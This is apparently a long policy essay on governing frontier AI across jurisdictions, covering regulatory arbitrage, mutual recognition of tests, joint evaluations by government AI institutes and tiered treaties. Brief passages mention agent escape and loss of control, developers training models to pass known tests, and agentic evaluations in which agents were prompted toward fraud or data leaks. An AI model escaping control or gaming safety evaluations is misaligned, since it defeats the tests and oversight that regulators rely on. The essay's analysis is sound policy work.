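The resource users Elinor Ostrom studied mostly lived near each other, shared a culture and could see what they were damaging. In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked which of her principles still apply to global resources and to the risks of new technologies. The last column of the table extends his assessment to frontier AI.

| Principle | Applies globally, according to Stern? | Difficulty for frontier AI |
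|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | No | Anyone can copy released or stolen model weights |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Possibly | One model serves customers everywhere |
| Users help make the rules | Yes | Most people at risk are outside the companies with the expertise |
| Monitors answer to the users | Yes | Developers control much of the evidence |
| Penalties start small and grow | Yes | The first failure could be irreversible |
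| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes | No court can compel both Washington and Beijing |
| Higher authorities let users make rules | Yes | A national government may override its states |
| Nested layers of organisation | Yes | There is no effective global layer |

The comparison with shared natural resources fails most clearly on boundaries, because a developer cannot exclude a rival from the risks the rival creates in the way a village can exclude outsiders from its forest. Penalties that start small are also better suited to a farmer who takes too much water than to a laboratory that loses control of a model.

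Learning from experience can also be harder at a global scale. Fish stocks recover within a human lifetime, so a community can correct a bad rule. Stern points out that some global damage can't be reversed in time, since carbon dioxide goes on warming the climate for at least a thousand years. AI also changes faster than rules might. Even on the older trend in AISI's hacking tests, AI performance would double about five times during a two-year revision of a rule.

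Stern would therefore add principles for global risks, including investment in science and plans for revising the rules. Monitoring compliance is easier for frontier AI than for the climate, because only a few companies train the most capable models, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels.

### Ships that choose their regulator

The main objection to polycentric orders is that companies will move to the laxest regulator, and other regulators will then relax their rules to keep companies from leaving. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by landing their goods further along the coast. It warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage, but names no developer that has moved to avoid them.

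The problem is much more familiar in shipping. Every merchant ship must sail under a country's flag, and that country is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register foreign-owned ships with few conditions on ownership, and together they hold more than 40% of the world's tonnage. An owner can change flag without moving the ship, its crew or its business, so conditions strongly favor a race to the bottom.

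But ships have to enter ports. After the tanker *Amoco Cadiz* spilled its oil off Brittany in 1978, European governments tightened their inspections, and in 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 countries agreed to coordinate them. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship whatever flag it flies. The authorities also publish a ranking of flags and inspect ships from poorly ranked ones more often, which gives a registry a commercial reason to improve.

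In *Flagging Standards* (2006), Elizabeth DeSombre found that this produced a race to the middle. Some large open registries raised their standards because their customers wanted access to ports, while traditional maritime states relaxed some of their own rules to keep ships from leaving. The system works less well where ships can avoid inspectors. Since 2022, a "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying sanctioned oil has used false flags or those of lax registries and avoided the strictest ports.

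### When strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Manufacturers built cleaner cars so they could sell in California, and then had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. Other states gained the right to adopt California's limits, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national ones. German carmakers with customers in California also supported stricter limits in Europe.

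Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that EU rules spread when five conditions hold:

- the EU market is too valuable to leave,
- the EU has the capacity to enforce its rules,
- it chooses to make them strict,
- the target cannot escape by moving, as consumers in Europe cannot, and
- companies find it too costly to make separate versions for different places.

Later evidence suggests that the last condition often fails for digital services. Apple put USB-C ports on its new iPhones worldwide in 2023, ahead of an EU deadline, because separate hardware would have been expensive. But when EU law required Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the EU. In 2018, shortly before the EU's data protection law took effect, Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones. Jens Frankenreiter's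 *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) found that the privacy policies of many American online services treated Europeans and Americans differently.

An example shows when each outcome occurs. Suppose complying with a strict rule costs a developer 10. Selling the compliant version elsewhere too would cost it another 5 in lost profits, while maintaining a second version would cost 20. Leaving the strict market would cost whatever that market is worth.

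| Situation | Strict version everywhere | Two versions | Leave the market | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market worth 50, second version costs 20 | 15 | 30 | 50 | Strict everywhere |
| Market worth 50, second version costs 2 | 15 | 12 | 50 | Two versions |
| Market worth 8, second version costs 20 | 15 | 30 | 8 | Leave |

The same developer may therefore follow the strict rule everywhere, follow it only where it is required, or stop selling there, depending on the size of the market and the cost of a second version. Moving its headquarters would not exempt it, because the rule applies to what it sells. If the rule applied only to companies based in the jurisdiction, the developer would benefit from moving whenever that cost less than complying. Lax rules spread most easily when moving is cheap and the harm occurs abroad, since the host government then gains business at little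 risk to its own people.

AI falls between cars and phone apps in how easily a company can vary its product by region. A developer can cheaply block a feature or delay a release in one region, but training a separate model for each region would be expensive. Tests and security measures that apply to the underlying model are therefore more likely to spread to other regions than limits on how customers use it. A rule that takes effect only when a model is sold also leaves a gap, because the developer may use a dangerous model internally, or someone may steal it, before it is sold anywhere.

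OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* shows both the spread of rules and the limits of that spread. OpenAI wrote it to meet both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and still uses its own Preparedness Framework alongside it. The document's four risk categories match the Code's: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage matches the one in California's law.

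Some duties still apply only in certain regions. OpenAI promises to update a model's safety report when its grounds for accepting the risks weaken, but only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees risk for EU purposes. The document covers released models but only some internal ones, so some models are not covered before they are sold.

The legal document also differs from OpenAI's own policy in ways that could matter under pressure. The two may define catastrophic risk differently, so the same model could cross a threshold in one and not in the other. The Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but the legal document has no such clause. OpenAI can revise the legal document too, though it must publicly explain material changes within 30 days. The legal document's manipulation category was copied from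 a strict rule, but its test is less strict because the document describes manipulation as an exploratory area without defined risk tiers.

### American states and the federal government

When New York borrowed from California, it gave up its ban on high-risk releases but set a shorter reporting deadline than California's. As in shipping, the result was closer to a race to the middle than to a race to the top or the bottom.

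States' freedom to keep experimenting with AI laws depends on the federal government. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, though his order cannot itself repeal them.

Supporters of federal pre-emption, which would override state laws, have a good argument that a single state is too small to manage the danger by Vincent Ostrom's first condition, because a model released in California can cause a disaster in Ohio. Complying with many separate laws also costs money, and United Nations University notes that start-ups often cannot afford the teams of lawyers that large technology companies can hire to deal with dozens of regimes.

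But the United States already meets the other two conditions. States can copy or coordinate their laws, and federal courts and Congress can settle conflicts between them. The effect of pre-emption on safety would depend on what replaced the state laws. If Congress overrode them without imposing duties of its own, it would end the states' experiments and leave most developers with voluntary promises.

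California could set its own car emissions limits only because federal law exempted it from a general ban on state standards. In June 2025, Congress and the president revoked federal permission for its latest rules, and California sued. The stability of a polycentric order therefore depends on whether its most powerful member is willing to leave the others their powers.

### One authority or many

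*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) uses the history of other international regimes to compare a single global institution for AI with many separate ones. The advantages of centralisation are power and efficiency. The Montreal Protocol encouraged countries to replace some ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No body had the authority to reconcile the ozone and climate regimes, and governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaching its rules.

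Taking part in many separate institutions is also a burden. Small countries and civil society groups cannot send experts to every meeting, while large states and companies can choose the forum that suits them. When developing countries raised intellectual property at one UN body, richer states moved the issue to another and later to the World Trade Organization.

However, central institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expect a central institution for AI to be especially hard to build, because a few states have far more at stake and far more expertise than the rest. A central body must also choose between demanding a lot of a few members and demanding a little of many. For example, negotiators weakened the Paris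 climate agreement so that the United States could join.

Cihon and colleagues also worry that a central institution could be brittle. If companies capture it, or it cannot adapt, it may block better efforts, whereas a decentralised system fails in the same way only if all its parts fail at once. That argument is sound for local harms, but for a weakest-link risk the failure of one part may be enough to harm everyone, as in the example of the ten regions. Because a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, they advise monitoring whether separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate and fill gaps, and do not recommend either design outright.

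In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) favour many centres of governance. They argue that AI changes too quickly for one institution and that duplicated efforts provide natural experiments. Their model is the internet, which has no central governing body and relies on a loose set of technical organisations. But they concede that the internet's designers had to add security later. A regulator of dangerous models might not have the chance to add safeguards later.

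Others want one authority for the most dangerous systems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Nick Bostrom argued more generally in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if technology ever let a small group cause mass destruction cheaply, preventing disaster would require the ability to stop every such group, and a single ungoverned territory could defeat the effort.

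Systems with many rule-makers have a real limit, but the International Atomic Energy Agency is less centralised than its admirers suggest. It inspects and reports, while national regulators license reactors and a separate group of states coordinates export controls. Enforcement falls to the UN Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. An AI agency would have the same difficulty enforcing its rules if the United States or China refused to comply.

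Another objection to a single authority is that people will keep disagreeing about how AI should behave. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) argues that societies stay stable because they have ways to resolve conflicts, even though their members continue to want different things. It rejects the idea that disputes are at root misunderstandings that better discussion would clear up. What counts as appropriate also depends on context, so an assistant for comedy writers should not behave like one for a kindergarten. Imposing one standard everywhere may impose one group's values on the rest.

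When Hugging Face was hacked in 2026, Boer and Sileno recount, the company had to install a Chinese model, GLM, to defend itself because the safeguards on other models blocked the hacking techniques it needed. A rule that distinguished verified defenders from anonymous users would have suited this case better than a uniform ban on help with hacking, though someone would still have had to decide who counted as a defender.

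Leibo and colleagues' argument is strongest for conduct whose effects stay within the community that permits it. It is weaker for theft of model weights or the escape of an agent, since the people harmed may belong to a different community and have no shared way to resolve the conflict, which their theory requires for stability. Regulators could therefore share rules for dangers that spread and set their own for the rest, though they would still disagree about some borderline cases.

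AI agents already cross such borders. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents that one organisation controls, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents that interact with unknown parties on the open internet. The last setting has no central authority, and governance, "where it exists, emerges polycentrically". By Vincent Ostrom's standard, many independent operators form a polycentric order only when they have general rules and some means of settling conflicts.

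The newest candidate for a global role is the World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed by China in 2025 and founded in July 2026. The United States is unlikely to accept its authority, given Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation", so for now it joins the existing centres. It could reduce fragmentation if it gave countries outside the main AI powers a voice and coordinated its work with theirs. If it issued rules that conflicted with American or European ones, developers and governments would have another forum to choose from and no agreed way to decide which rules prevailed.

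## Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, each party accepts what the other has approved, even though their rules or procedures differ. Unlike harmonisation, which would replace both sets of rules with one, it leaves both in place. If California and the EU accepted each other's checks, a developer that sells in both could avoid proving the same thing twice. AI companies have an interest in mutual recognition. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they will not want to give access in many tailored ways, or wait through repeated evaluations that produce the same evidence.

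### Four things one party can accept from another

People use the term for several arrangements that carry different risks.

| What A accepts | What A still decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B's rules | Almost nothing, since whatever is lawful in B is lawful in A | Many goods sold within the EU |
| B's test results | Whether the result is good enough | A laboratory in B takes a measurement and A applies its own limit |
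| B's inspectors | The rules, which B's inspectors apply on A's behalf | European laboratories that certify radio equipment to American rules |
| B's measures as equivalent | The level of protection, and whether B's different measures reach it | Food safety under World Trade Organization rules |

Suppose an AI model succeeds in 6 out of 10 simulated attacks when B's regulator tests it. A restricts models that succeed more than 5 times in 10, and B restricts only those that succeed more than 8 times in 10. If A accepts B's rules, the model goes on sale in A without restriction. If A accepts only the test result, it restricts the model without repeating the test. If A accepts B's inspectors, they apply A's limit and restrict the model on A's behalf. Under equivalence, A might admit the model anyway if B limited the damage in another way, for example by making the developer check every customer's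 identity.

A is exposed to B's looser limit if it accepts B's rules, but only to B's mistakes if it accepts B's test results or inspectors. Those mistakes can do as much damage as the looser limit if B tests badly.

### How recognition can lower protection

Suppose A's tests miss 5% of dangerous products and B's miss 20%. Under mutual recognition, a product that previously needed A's approval to enter A's market can enter with B's instead. If B's test is cheaper or quicker, developers will choose it, and the share of dangerous products that reach A's customers will rise from 5% to 20%.

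The share of dangerous products that get through can rise further if a developer that fails one test is allowed to try the other. B stops 80% of dangerous products, but A misses 5% of those when their developers try again there, which adds 4 percentage points to the share.

| What a product needs to enter A's market | Dangerous products that get through |
|---|---|
| A's approval | 5% |
| Either approval, with one attempt | 20% if developers choose B |
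| Either approval, with a second attempt after a refusal | 24% |
| Both approvals | 1% |

The last two figures assume that the regulators make their mistakes independently. Under the third arrangement, A's customers are less safe than B's were before the agreement, so regulators that recognise each other's approvals should also recognise each other's refusals.

This can happen even if B's test is no cheaper. A developer that suspects a fault in its product has a reason to pick the regulator less likely to find it, even if honest developers have no preference.

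### When recognition lasts

A gains from recognition only if the savings outweigh the extra harm. Suppose A's test costs 1 per product, one product in 100 is dangerous, and each dangerous product that gets through does 2,000 of harm. Each extra percentage point of missed dangers then adds 0.2 of harm per product. Dropping the test saves 1, so A can tolerate five extra points, for a miss rate of up to 10%. At B's miss rate of 20%, the extra harm would be 3 per product. If each dangerous product did only 500 of harm, the extra harm would be 0.75 per product, and A would gain from recognition.

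By this calculation, recognition should lapse if B's miss rate goes above 10%. Without this limit, B could attract more business by testing less and less.

The parties also need similar aims, because B may test carefully for something other than what worries A. If A cares about two equally common dangers, and B tests for only one of them and misses 5% of cases, B approves 52.5% of the products that A considers dangerous. Testing more carefully for that one danger would lower the figure to 50% at best.

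A cannot observe B's miss rate directly, so it also has to trust B's regulator. Suppose A thinks the rate is either 7% or 20%. With the figures above, recognition is worthwhile only if A puts the chance of the higher rate at 23% or less. A could improve its estimate by giving B's regulator 50 products with known faults. On average, the regulator would miss three or four of them if its rate were 7% and ten if it were 20%.

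Finally, A needs a right to withdraw, or B has nothing to lose by slipping below the minimum. Suppose B gains 3 a year by cutting corners and would be 5 a year worse off once A withdrew. Over ten years, B comes out ahead only if A takes more than six years and three months to notice. But withdrawal also hurts A, whose customers lose products they rely on, so B may doubt that A would do it. A power to suspend recognition for one product or one laboratory is easier to use, so B is more likely to believe that A would use it.

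### Blackcurrant liqueur and the single market

The best-known form of mutual recognition comes from the European Court of Justice's ruling in *Cassis de Dijon* (1979). German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, so the German authorities refused to let the retailer Rewe import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15% to 20%. The court ruled against Germany, holding that there was no valid reason to exclude a drink lawfully produced and sold in another member state.

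Germany had warned that under this approach, the lowest alcohol content permitted anywhere would become the common standard. This is the same process as in the numerical example, and the judges did not deny that it could happen. They answered that buyers could learn a drink's strength and origin from its label. Germany also argued that weak drinks build up a tolerance to alcohol. The judges replied that Germans could already buy plenty of weak drinks and diluted many of the strong ones.

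The argument about labels works when buyers bear the consequences of their own choice, but a label would not help the victims of a stolen AI model, who never chose it. Recognition was also conditional from the beginning, because the European Court of Justice let member states keep rules necessary for public health, consumer protection, fair trading and tax supervision.

From 1985, the EU set common essential safety requirements for many riskier goods, such as machinery and toys, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. Mutual recognition mainly governs goods that EU legislation does not cover. A 2008 regulation was meant to stop national authorities from creating unlawful obstacles to these goods, but EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2017)796* records that an evaluation between 2014 and 2016 still found the principle not working as it should. According to EU Monitor's *Explanatory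 Memorandum to COM(2017)796*, the European Commission proposed letting companies declare that their product was already lawfully on sale elsewhere, and adding a way to resolve disputes over refusals. The resulting regulation has applied since April 2020.

The principle of mutual recognition has lasted more than four decades, but with a great deal of support. EU members share a court whose rulings bind them all, yet they still needed two regulations to make their officials accept ordinary goods from each other.

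### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States have no such court. In May 1998 they signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered six sectors and took effect that December. In most of these sectors, each side kept its own rules but agreed to let laboratories on the other side certify that products met them. For medicines, they planned to recognize each other's factory inspections as equivalent.

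| Sector | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | Worked |
| Recreational boats | Came into operation, with little trade affected |
| Electrical safety | Failed |
| Medical devices | Hardly used |
| Medicines | Stalled, then revived in 2017 |

In the two most successful sectors, laboratories measured things like radio emissions with established methods. The American telecommunications regulator was also starting to rely on private certifiers at home, so accepting foreign ones was a smaller change.

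Agreed test methods are not enough for mutual recognition. Electrical safety also had established tests, but OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, insisted on vetting each European laboratory itself. Trade officials had negotiated the agreement, but independent agencies had to carry it out and would have been blamed for an accident.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had three years to judge whether European inspectorates were equivalent to its own, but it did not finish. In 2012 Congress gave it clearer powers to rely on foreign inspections, and from 2014 its staff observed audits of European inspectorates. A revised agreement took effect in November 2017 with eight countries whose inspectorates the FDA had approved. The FDA approved the last EU member's inspectorate in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement was signed.

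The revival suggests that trust can be built slowly, one regulator at a time. In *Transnational Mutual Recognition Regimes* (2005), Kalypso Nicolaïdis and Gregory Shaffer discuss what they call managed mutual recognition, which is partial, conditional and reversible. The medicines agreement fits this model, since the FDA could begin with the inspectorates it trusted and add others later.

### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

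Aviation regulators trusted each other much more. Under a transatlantic agreement in force since 2011, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues its own approval for an American aircraft but relies heavily on the work of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Both approved Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA did not fully understand how powerful the software had become. One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

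The aircraft had formally needed approval from both the FAA and EASA. In the numerical example, requiring two approvals let through only 1% of dangerous products, but that figure holds only if the two tests are independent. The more EASA relied on the FAA's findings, the less protection its own approval could add.

China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second crash, and EASA followed a day later, before the FAA did. EASA then reviewed the flight controls itself and conducted its own test flights. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, with some additional conditions.

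The agreement survived. EASA had the right to act alone when its trust failed, and afterwards it examined Boeing's new designs more closely instead of abandoning recognition. It helped that both regulators wanted safe aircraft and that aviation has international minimum rules. But the right to withdraw protected nobody until two crashes provided the evidence for using it. If the first failure could cause irreversible harm, a party would need another way to learn that its partner's tests were failing.

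The 737 MAX was a new version of a design first certified in 1967, so regulators concentrated on what had changed. The EU Code of Practice exempts AI models similar to existing ones from outside evaluation, which carries the same risk because it relies on someone noticing which changes matter.

### Data transfers that courts struck down

EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to countries without adequate protection. The European Commission has made three one-way findings of equivalence for transfers to the United States, each time because a special arrangement made protection adequate.

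| Arrangement | Commission's decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 | The Court of Justice struck it down in October 2015 |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 | The Court of Justice struck it down in July 2020 |
| Data Privacy Framework | July 2023 | The EU's General Court rejected a challenge in September 2025, and the challenger appealed |

Under all three, American companies certify that they follow certain privacy principles, but their promises cannot bind the American government. The Austrian campaigner Max Schrems brought the first two cases after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The judges required protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. They found that American law gave intelligence agencies too much access to Europeans' data and didn't give Europeans enough chance to challenge it.

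The two sides had different aims here, and better procedures only partly made up for that. The United States put its intelligence needs first, while EU law treats privacy as a fundamental right. The Commission had negotiated the deals and wanted them to continue, but a court could end them. In 2020 it struck down Privacy Shield without a grace period for the more than 5,000 companies that relied on it.

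Each time, the two governments negotiated a replacement, because both gained from the trade. Strong demand for recognition can evidently restore it after a collapse, but that demand did not prevent the next one. The current framework also relies on American institutions that a president can change. In January 2025 the White House removed three members of the board that oversees whether intelligence agencies respect privacy.

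### Foreign assessors under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act allows recognition of the third kind, in which one party accepts the other's inspectors. The Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, lets the EU authorise assessment bodies from another country to check AI systems against EU rules. The country must have an agreement with the EU, and the bodies must meet the same requirements as European ones or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The European Commission's *Recital 127* urges the Commission to pursue such agreements. The EU did not change Article 39 when it amended the Act in July 2026.

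An American or Japanese assessor could then certify, say, recruitment software for sale in Europe. It could not approve a frontier model this way, because Article 39 covers assessments of high-risk AI systems, which the Act defines by their use. The Act has the Commission supervise general-purpose models.

Assessors lack finished standards to apply, even for high-risk systems. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), acknowledges that both the technical standards and the national assessment frameworks are late. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the May deal that led to the law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so that the standards could be ready.

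The same regulation uses equivalence within the EU. The Commission may limit a requirement of the AI Act for a product if another EU law on that product already protects health, safety or fundamental rights to an equivalent level. This is much easier to judge than equivalence with a foreign country's law, since the same institutions wrote both laws. The American states that accept compliance with substantially equivalent federal standards are in a similar position.

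Accreditation bodies check the competence of laboratories and certifiers, and two international networks, IAF and ILAC, already let these bodies rely on each other's accreditations. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) considers these networks the infrastructure for mutual recognition but notes that they must first be extended to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI rules, gives a country credit for belonging to them even if nobody there can test a frontier model.

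Companies can also obtain a certificate under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) stresses that the certificate does not show that a particular system complies with the AI Act. A foreign regulator that accepted it would learn little about the company's models.

### Joint tests by government institutes

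Government AI institutes have come closest to sharing evaluations of the models themselves. Their international network, which includes Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and six other members, has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot, in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, covered several languages and cybersecurity, and the third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later joint test as of November 2026 and noted that the United States did not take part in the third.

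The third was the largest, and the institutes ran it mainly to learn how to test agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, and others could lead it to leak private information. Two other models judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and human annotators judged the same transcripts.

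The AI judges often disagreed with the humans. Depending on the language, one gave a different verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Some disagreements were about the rule rather than the facts. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. The institutes also had trouble deciding whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

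Disagreement on this scale would make it hard for A to tell whether B's tests miss 5% or 20% of dangerous models. Two regulators could run the same test on the same model and report different miss rates because they used different judges.

The cybersecurity part of the exercise revealed faults in the tests. An automated search found signs of trouble in the test environment, such as missing files or unresponsive services, in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one task, the instructions misnamed a file, which caused four failures in ten attempts. Every attempt at another task failed, apparently because the test computer could not reach a website that worked in an ordinary browser. A regulator that attributed these failures to the models would have underestimated their hacking ability.

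Test settings also go out of date. Seah and colleagues found that doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million brought almost no additional successes. They warned that stronger models might need more tokens, and GPT-5.5 later did in AISI's tests. If an agreement had fixed the test settings of 2025, its tests would have underestimated the models of 2026.

The institutes' network has since made some progress, completing its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers how to choose benchmarks, how to set up and score a test so that others can compare the results, and how to bring out a model's full ability. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, explains that the guidance concerns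 tests that need no human judgement of each answer, where another language model often does the scoring. Guidance on agents, where AI judges did poorly in the joint test, is still to come.

*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, AISI's account of the network's discussions from February, records that the participants had also not agreed on how uniform reports should be, how much evaluators should disclose, or how to test a complete AI system as opposed to the model inside it. Several institutes have since published their own proposals.

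### Agreements reached by December 2026

No government appears to have agreed to accept another's approval or test results for a frontier model in place of its own. Several have agreed on preparatory steps.

| Agreement | What the parties will do |
|---|---|
| Canada and South Korea, July 2026 | Exchange information and methods, and support compatible standards for evaluation |
| Britain and Canada, October 2026 | Develop compatible standards "to enable recognition" of good security practice, and explore coordinated evaluations |
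| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Develop a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format |

The first comes from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026). The second, in the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), is the only one that mentions recognition. That recognition would cover companies' security practices, and neither country commits to accepting the other's tests.

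Governments including Japan and the Netherlands endorsed the Paris Declaration, as did companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is not binding, and an expert quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* expects it to fail without regulators to follow it up. A standard format for risk assessments would still help with mutual recognition, because a regulator cannot accept a foreign assessment that it cannot compare with its own.

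Access to models is less secure than these agreements suggest. In October, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn a request that American developers withhold new models from Britain's institute until release. Washington could make such a request again, and a country that had given up its own tests in favour of Britain's would then have no results before release.

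### What recognition of AI tests still lacks

The most important gap is the lack of settled test methods for AI. The sectors where mutual recognition worked in 1998 had established ways of measuring radio emissions, whereas AI evaluators still disagree about what counts as a failure. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that others have difficulty verifying or reproducing the results developers use to argue that a system is safe, because evaluation methods are not standardised.

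Many governments also have not said what test result would be good enough. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that they tend to name the same kinds of test but seldom state thresholds. Only 4 of the 136 provisions it examined, from two jurisdictions, include tests of whether people can stop or override a system. Ninety provisions include self-assessment, and thirty allow an independent assessor. When developers assess themselves, a foreign regulator that recognises the result is relying only on the developer's word, as with the American companies in the data transfer deals.

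Neither the United States nor the European Union licenses frontier models before release, so for now they have few approvals to exchange. Each could begin by accepting the other's test results while still applying its own limits. This would save developers some repeated testing without binding either side to the other's view of acceptable risk.

A party that recognizes another's AI tests would also have less control over AI models than it has over aircraft. EASA could keep the 737 MAX out of European airspace. If A withdraws recognition from B, it can keep a model out of its own market, but someone may still steal the model from B and use it against A. The threat to withdraw recognition puts pressure on B only because B's developers would lose business.

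The most important test results are also the hardest for another institute to check. Canada's institute argues for openness about methods but would withhold sensitive details of biological and cyber tests, since these could help attackers or let developers train models to pass. The American benchmark for cyber capabilities is classified. Two institutes could get around this by testing the same models, with faults planted in them, and comparing how many faults each finds. Neither would have to reveal its questions, and each would learn something about the other's miss rate, on which the case for recognition depends.

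## Tiered rules

Unlike mutual recognition, which leaves each party under its own law, a tiered rule puts different duties into one agreement. The tiers can be divided in four ways.

| Tiers by | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Keep in parties that can afford less | The EU's AI Act has lighter requirements for smaller firms |
| Capability or risk | Put the burden where the danger is | Only the most capable general-purpose models fall under the Act's safety duties |
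| Date | Give parties time to adapt | Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply |
| Chapter | Let parties join on the subjects they agree about | xAI signed one of the three chapters of the EU's Code of Practice |

### Lighter duties and side payments

Suppose a uniform testing rule costs developers A and B 12 each and is worth 20 to A and 10 to B. B would lose 2, so it refuses, and A misses out on a gain of 8. A could offer B a lighter duty that costs B 6. The rule would then prevent less harm, so its value would fall to 8 for B and 15 for A, leaving B with a gain of 2 and A with a gain of 3. Or A could keep the full rule and pay B 3 to accept it, in which case B would gain 1 and A would gain 5.

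| Arrangement | B's net gain | A's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform rule, if B accepted | −2 | 8 |
| Lighter duty for B | 2 | 3 |
| Full duty for both, A pays B 3 | 1 | 5 |

Either change is enough to keep the agreement from failing. A prefers the payment and B prefers the lighter duty, but any payment between 4 and 5 would leave both better off than the lighter duty would.

The lighter duty works only if B's weaker precautions do limited damage. If the risk were a weakest-link one and the lighter duty halved both benefits, A would spend 12 to gain 10 and B would spend 6 to gain 5, so neither would sign. The payment would still work. The lighter duty could also drive out other members, since a third developer that gained only 1 from the full rule would leave if B's weaker precautions exposed it to 2 more in expected harm.

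Once B has a discount, every other party has a reason to claim that its costs are as high as B's. The criterion for assigning parties to tiers therefore needs to be hard to fake.

### Why large agreements are hard to sustain

B may do better by refusing both offers and letting the others sign, since it would still benefit from the lower risk. No outside power enforces a treaty between states, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) studied two models of such treaties and found that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

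Suppose ten identical countries can each take a precaution that costs 10 and gives every country, itself included, the same benefit. Members of the agreement take the precaution only if their combined benefit from it exceeds its cost.

| Benefit to each country from one precaution | Members of the stable agreement | Net gain per member | Net gain per country if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
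| 1.6 | 7 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, three members each pay 10 and get 12. If one left, the other two would get only 8 each and would stop paying, so the leaver would lose its net gain of 2. A fourth country would pay 10 to gain only 4 more, so it stays out. All ten countries sign only in the last row, where full cooperation is worth just 1 to each.

Differences between countries can improve this result if some countries pay others. Barrett returned to the question in 2001, considering two types of country that cared about the environment to different degrees. According to Sakamoto, he showed that strong asymmetry can reduce free-riding and that side payments can enlarge the agreement.

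In a variant of the middle row, two keen countries gain 6 from each precaution and eight reluctant ones gain only 0.5, so the average is still 1.6. Without the others, the two keen countries would both take the precaution and gain 2 each. They could also pay each reluctant country 10 to take it, splitting the total equally. All ten would then act, leaving each keen country with 10 and each reluctant one with 5. Neither keen country would leave, because the other could not afford to continue alone. A reluctant country that left would drop from 5 to 4.5.

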